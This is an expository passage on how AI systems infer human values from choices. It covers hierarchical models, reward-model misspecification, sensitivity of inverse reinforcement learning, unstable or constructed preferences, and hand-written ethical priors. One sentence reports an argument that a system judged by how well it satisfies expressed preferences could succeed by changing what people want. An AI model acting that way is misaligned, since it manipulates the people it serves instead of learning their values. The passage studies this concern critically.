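Exact cancellation is an extreme case, but partial cancellation can also mislead. If Ann wanted slightly more than half of the money to go to her nephew in the long run, she would again tend to choose him each time, and a standard model would imply that he should get everything.

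Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly about their priorities, in words and structured questions, and using the answers to interpret their comparisons. They have not yet tested this. In their model, stating where the other grant goes would also help. If Ann were told that her nephew already has one grant, she would give the other to the stranger.

### Which parameters the data determine

Someone fitting a hierarchical model can use these results to check which upper-level parameters the data could determine. If the data for a row of the table are missing, the estimate comes from the prior or the model's assumed form.

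| Upper-level quantity | Data that can determine it | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing each option | One answer per person | Respondents represent the population |
| How much people stably differ | Two answers from each person to the same question | People don't just repeat a remembered answer |
| Whether there are small, committed minorities | Four or more such answers | Each person's view stays the same |
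| Which values go together | Answers to different questions from each person, or rankings | Each person's values stay the same |
| Average strength of preference | Varied stakes, or response times | Utility grows with the stakes, or everyone shares a threshold |
| Share with no preference | An option to abstain | People abstain only when they have no preference |
| Weight on equality across decisions | Questions about whole rules or stated priorities | People can judge a rule as a whole |
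| How much people differ in consistency | A known value for part of the formula | That value is correct |

Few datasets record the same person answering the same question twice, but a model with shared features can partly make up for this. In the Moral Machine, for example, two dilemmas that both involve an infant act as repeated questions about the weight a person gives to infants. People are also less likely to remember and repeat an answer when the dilemmas differ. This approach assumes that the weight is the same in both dilemmas. If it isn't, the model will treat a real difference between the situations as inconsistency in the person.

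Researchers can test how much the results depend on the prior by fitting the model several times with different priors. If doubling the prior estimate of how much people differ nearly doubles the posterior estimate, the data contain little information about how much people differ. Researchers should also vary the form of the model, for example by replacing the bell curve with a distribution that allows committed minorities. When two forms fit equally well but make different predictions about an individual, the easiest remedy is often to ask some of the same people another question.

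## What happens when the assumed structure of values is wrong

Asking people more questions helps only if the model can represent their answers. Every method so far assumes some structure, such as six principles or a single scale of reward, which lets it learn from few answers. When that structure is wrong, the model still learns quickly but reaches false conclusions.

### What structure buys and what it costs

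Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, give a simple example of the benefit. People compare every pair among K answers to a question, the same number of times per pair. An unrestricted preference model estimates each pair separately, from the share of people who chose one answer over the other. A reward model assumes that each answer has a single score r, and that

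P(i over j) = 0.5 + r(i) − r(j)

It can therefore estimate an answer's score from every comparison that includes that answer. If the assumption is true, the upper limit on the reward model's error is smaller by a factor of about √K.

Suppose people compare each pair of ten answers 20 times, for a total of 900 comparisons. When preferences are close to even, the typical error for one pair is about 11 percentage points with separate estimates and 5 with the reward model. Separate estimates would need about 4,500 comparisons to be as accurate.

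The reward model fails when preferences are circular. One person's preferences can be circular because, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains, different attributes can dominate different comparisons. For example, a woman might be comparing three jobs. A is the most interesting and pays least, C is the dullest and pays most, and B is in between on both. When the pay is similar she goes by interest, so she picks A over B and B over C. But the gap in pay between A and C is too large to ignore, so she picks C over A. If she makes each of these choices 70% of the time, the reward model gives all three jobs the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. More comparisons only narrow its estimates around 50%, while the unrestricted model's estimates would approach 70%.

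The result also depends on how often people compare each pair. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. If the data contain eight times as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, the model predicts that the woman picks A over B 66% of the time, but B over C and C over A only 42% of the time, so it gets the direction wrong for the last two pairs.

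A wrong structure can still be the better choice when data are scarce. In the example with ten answers, the reward model beats separate estimates as long as its false assumption distorts a pair's share by less than 10 percentage points. With 200 comparisons per pair, that limit falls to about 3 percentage points. A structure that works well for a newcomer may therefore be too rigid for someone who has answered hundreds of questions.

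However, giving up the structure means collecting many more comparisons. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), any departure from the Bradley-Terry model raises the number needed for n answers from roughly n log n to n². For 1,000 answers, ignoring constants, that is about 7,000 versus a million. If small errors are acceptable, it may be better to keep the simpler model.

### A missing value

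If a model leaves out something people care about, another value can absorb its effect. Stanley and colleagues warn that without a term for altruism, concern for others looks like dislike of inequality. A little algebra shows why. Suppose a woman values her partner's points half as much as her own:

own + 0.5 × other = 1.5 × own + 0.5 × (other − own)

The right-hand side has no altruism term. It describes someone who dislikes being ahead of her partner and enjoys being behind. Yet it fits her choices in every game, so we could not detect the mistake from any choice she makes. Stanley and colleagues could separate altruism from feelings about inequality because their function raises payoffs and gaps to different powers. Their estimates of altruism, envy and guilt therefore depend on whether those powers are correct.

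The model's predictions also go wrong if its designers assume that nobody enjoys being behind, as Fehr and Schmidt did in their 1999 model. With that restriction, a model without altruism can still fit all the woman's choices when she is ahead. But suppose she has 4 points, her partner has 6, and she can give the partner another 4 without losing any of her own. This raises her true utility by 2, so with β = 1 she does it with probability 0.88, but the model predicts 0.50. A system using this model to act on her behalf would have no reason to do a favour for a better-off friend, even if she lost nothing by it.

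Some experiments cannot reveal that the assumed structure of values is wrong. In a standard dictator game, one player divides a fixed sum, so giving to the other player is the same as narrowing the gap between them. A hierarchical model that learned from 10,000 such players could estimate a very precise group norm for guilt and then apply it to people who feel no guilt.

### A wrong choice rule

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe how an observer can misread what someone wants by misjudging what they can do, what they know or what they are planning. For example, if a man walks to a café that has closed, an observer who assumes he knew it was closed will conclude that he wanted a walk.

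In their example about planning, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. They compared two models of her. The first assumed that she plans perfectly apart from random noise, and after six days it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finished it on the ninth day, this model attributed her whole record to noise, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

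A model that is wrong about a person's values can predict her actions better than one that is right about them. Suppose a student spends 99 days on dull exercises to pass an exam on day 100. A model in which she enjoys dull exercises predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the exam could reach 100%, but Steinhardt and Evans point out that a few small errors about how she prepares would make it less accurate than the first model. Short records of many people are very useful for learning the upper level of a hierarchy, but they make this problem harder because few of them will include the day of the exam.

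*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that for any choice rule that varies smoothly with the rewards, including softmax, the inferred reward function can be very wrong even when the assumed behaviour is only a tiny bit different from the actual behaviour. A tiny error in the assumptions about how heavily the person discounts the future, or about how the environment works, can also produce a very large error in the inferred reward function.

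Suppose, for example, that on Nora's trip to the café, staying at home is worth 0 and the cake is worth 5 points, one step after she boards the bus. An observer assumes that she values a reward one step away at 90% of its full worth. One reward function that fits her behavior has 5 points for the cake and nothing else. Another has the same 5 points, plus 900 for boarding the bus and minus 1,000 on arrival. At 90% the extra amounts cancel, and the trip is worth 4.5 points under both functions. But if Nora actually values the later reward at 91%, the trip is worth −5.45 points under the second function, and a system that had settled on that function would keep her at home.

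Nobody would propose that second function. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true one stays in the set. A structured prior restricts the set by making 900 points for boarding a bus extremely improbable. Structure can therefore protect an inference from small errors in the choice rule, as well as reduce the number of answers needed.

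This may explain why Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They also found that a tiny bias designed by an adversary can cause a huge error in the inferred reward. But they proved that, under a condition called log-concavity, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of behaviour. Log-concavity roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a chocolate lover switch to vanilla.

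The researchers tested this in simulated mazes and a spacecraft-landing game. The ten people who played the game tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the researchers moved their assumed model from a near-perfect pilot towards the way people actually flew. However, each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, which is a far stronger structure than any list of human values could provide.

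Skalse and Abate object that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which is rare in practice. They also object that it measures error as the distance between the numbers that define two reward functions, because a reward function and its exact opposite are close on this measure if the numbers are small. Better models of behaviour still seem to help. In a longer paper, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and others in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate ones reduced them.

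Assuming the wrong positive β only rescales a person's inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate proved this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms it. But the scale matters when a model pools people. Suppose one person values A above B by 2 points and has a β of 1, while another values B above A by 3 points and has a β of 0.5. A model that assumes a β of 1 for both will estimate the second person's preference at 1.5 points. It will then put the average preference at 0.25 points in favour of A, when the true average is 0.5 points in favour of B.

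### A prior copied from people who misjudge one another

A system could also start with the right list of values and the right choice rule, but take its group norms from what people believe about each other. The students in Stanley and colleagues' experiment expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, but the reverse was true. A system that copied their expectations might assume a new client would be happy to take the larger share of a joint bonus.

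This kind of error shrinks as the system sees more of a person's choices. In the survey of animal welfare, suppose the system believes the population average is 8 when it is really 10. With partial pooling, its estimates will be too low by an average of 1.6 points after one answer, 1 point after four and 0.4 after sixteen. If the system learns the norm from many people's choices, the error will disappear for newcomers too. The error is most likely to last when the data are people's opinions about others, as in much written text, so a prior taken from a language model may contain such errors.

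### Whether there is a stable value to infer

The cases so far assume that people have definite values and the model is wrong about them. Some psychologists doubt that people have such values before someone asks. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic later argued that people construct preferences when they need them. A system that learned from choices would give these people the safer bet, while one that learned from prices would give them the riskier one.

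Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published the experiment with social security numbers in 2003. Students treated the last two digits of their number as a price, said whether they would pay it for various goods, and then stated the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered about $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered about $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball. In another experiment, the first payment people considered for listening to an unpleasant noise affected how much they later demanded, but they consistently demanded more for longer noises. The researchers called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness".

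Consistent answers within one session are therefore weak evidence of a stable value. The students in the study by Delton and colleagues mostly kept to one switching point, but that point might have been different if the questions had started elsewhere. Pooling removes these effects only if they vary at random from person to person. If an interface shows everyone the same suggested donation, a hierarchical model will incorrectly treat the effect of the suggestion as a group norm.

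Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this criticism to AI training in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They distinguish constructed preferences, which carry some information about what a person cares about, from answers with no preference behind them. In tests on two datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The removed raters may have had real but unusual views, so the reversals do not prove that their answers did not reflect preferences. The reversals still show how much a group's apparent values can depend on whose answers developers trust.

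Systems may also help create the preferences they measure. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system judged only by how well it satisfies the preferences people express could succeed by changing what they want.

One reply is that abstract values may be steadier than particular choices. Averaging alone would produce some of this steadiness. In the animal welfare survey, two single answers from the same person on different days would correlate at only 0.2, but two averages of sixteen answers would correlate at 0.8. Michele Vecchione and colleagues also found direct evidence of stability when they followed young Italian adults for eight years. The participants' positions relative to one another on Schwartz's ten values were fairly stable.

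But abstract questions don't always get stable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people's answers about political issues had little relation to their own earlier answers. People may also interpret the same word differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean supportive, even if each is consistent for years. Even a stable value may predict little, as van den Berg and colleagues found for moral values.

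The keyboard experiment suggests that the order in which people rank things is more stable than the amounts they assign to them. A system could reasonably be fairly confident that someone ranks family above money, but much less confident about how much money they would give up for a cousin. To test the reply fairly, researchers would ask the same people equal numbers of abstract and concrete questions a year apart, with different wording each time.

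### Loosening and testing the structure

Flexible priors are one remedy. A nonparametric prior can add a new kind of category when the old ones fit badly, and a similar prior could add a value. But the data must record the features of the options that the new value concerns. If no record shows which eggs came from caged hens, we can't infer that a shopper cares about hens, whatever prior we use. Stanley and colleagues compared hundreds of utility functions, a more limited approach that works if one of the candidates contains the missing term. Each addition also reduces the amount of data that assuming a structure saves.

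Developers can look for missing values by testing a model on choices from kinds of situation it has not seen. A model without altruism could predict choices in new dictator games perfectly but fail on the free favour described above. It would predict that 10 of 20 people like the woman in that example would accept, when about 18 would. For the student with the dull exercises, developers could test whether she carries on after the exam is cancelled.

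Formenti and colleagues trained five preference models on separate data and looked for disagreements between them to find comparisons worth asking people about. The models' average prediction was right for 92% of the comparisons on which they disagreed least and 59% of those on which they disagreed most. The study used a language model in place of human judges. The method cannot detect errors that all the models share. If all five omit the same human value, they may confidently agree on a wrong answer.

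Wide uncertainty at the top level limits the damage from wrong group norms, because individuals' answers then count for more. The worst-case approach of Lazzati and Metelli can limit the damage from other errors, but only if the system's candidate reward functions include the person's true one. Widening the uncertainty about guilt and envy does not help the system infer an altruist's values if the model requires both to be zero or positive.

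Asking people directly can reveal values that nobody put in the model, though the way developers ask affects the answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers found that they could improve the learned reward function by training people to express preferences in the form the algorithm assumed, or by changing only the question. This is useful when a task has a known goal, but for a value such as fairness, the training could teach people to leave out whatever the model cannot represent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions later, rewording them, changing the order of the options and asking several questions about the same value. These checks require more answers, but they help a system decide how far to trust what people say.

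### Writing ethical priors by hand

Designers could also write some values into the prior. *Embedding Ethical Priors into AI Systems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these values would guide a system without binding it, much as moral intuitions guide people, and would reduce the data it needs. For example, designers might set the prior probability that an action is permissible at 0.1 if it restricts someone's autonomy. If a nurse then stopped a confused patient from walking into traffic, and the evidence about the case were 20 times as likely for a permissible action as for an impermissible one, the probability that the nurse's action was permissible would rise to 0.69.

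Commenters on the post objected that it assumes away the main difficulty, which is turning ethics into numbers. They also noted that it would mostly get these numbers from examples and human feedback, which developers could use to train the system directly. One commenter thought that learning a prior could be valuable if it taught a system to correct for errors in human feedback, but the post does not discuss such errors.

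The post also confuses values with facts. Its example of a medical system sets the prior probability of a serious diagnosis at 0.8 because missing a serious illness is worse than a false alarm. If only 5% of patients with those symptoms are seriously ill, that prior is much too high. The harm of missing an illness belongs in the utility function. If missing an illness is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary test, the system should order the test whenever the probability of illness is above about 1%.

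There is a stronger case for writing principles into a system. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) proposes a hybrid approach that combines ethical reasoning with observation, because how people behave does not establish how they ought to behave. This argument is about what a system should do, not what a particular person values. For example, a designer could forbid a system to help with fraud and still let it learn that a client is tempted to commit it.

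Hand-written numbers seem to be the weakest part of the approach. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, found that reward functions derived from mathematical models of ethics were more consistent and performed better than ones programmers had set by hand. This result favours writing down the form of a value and estimating its weight from data.

An editor's note to Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* argues similarly that hand-written models of human bias will be incomplete but better than assuming that people choose perfectly, and that developers can improve them as they discover failures. The same reasoning supports a hand-written prior on values, as long as it can be corrected. In the autonomy example, strong evidence overcame a prior of 0.1. If the designers had set the prior to 0, Bayes' rule would have kept the probability at 0 whatever the system observed.
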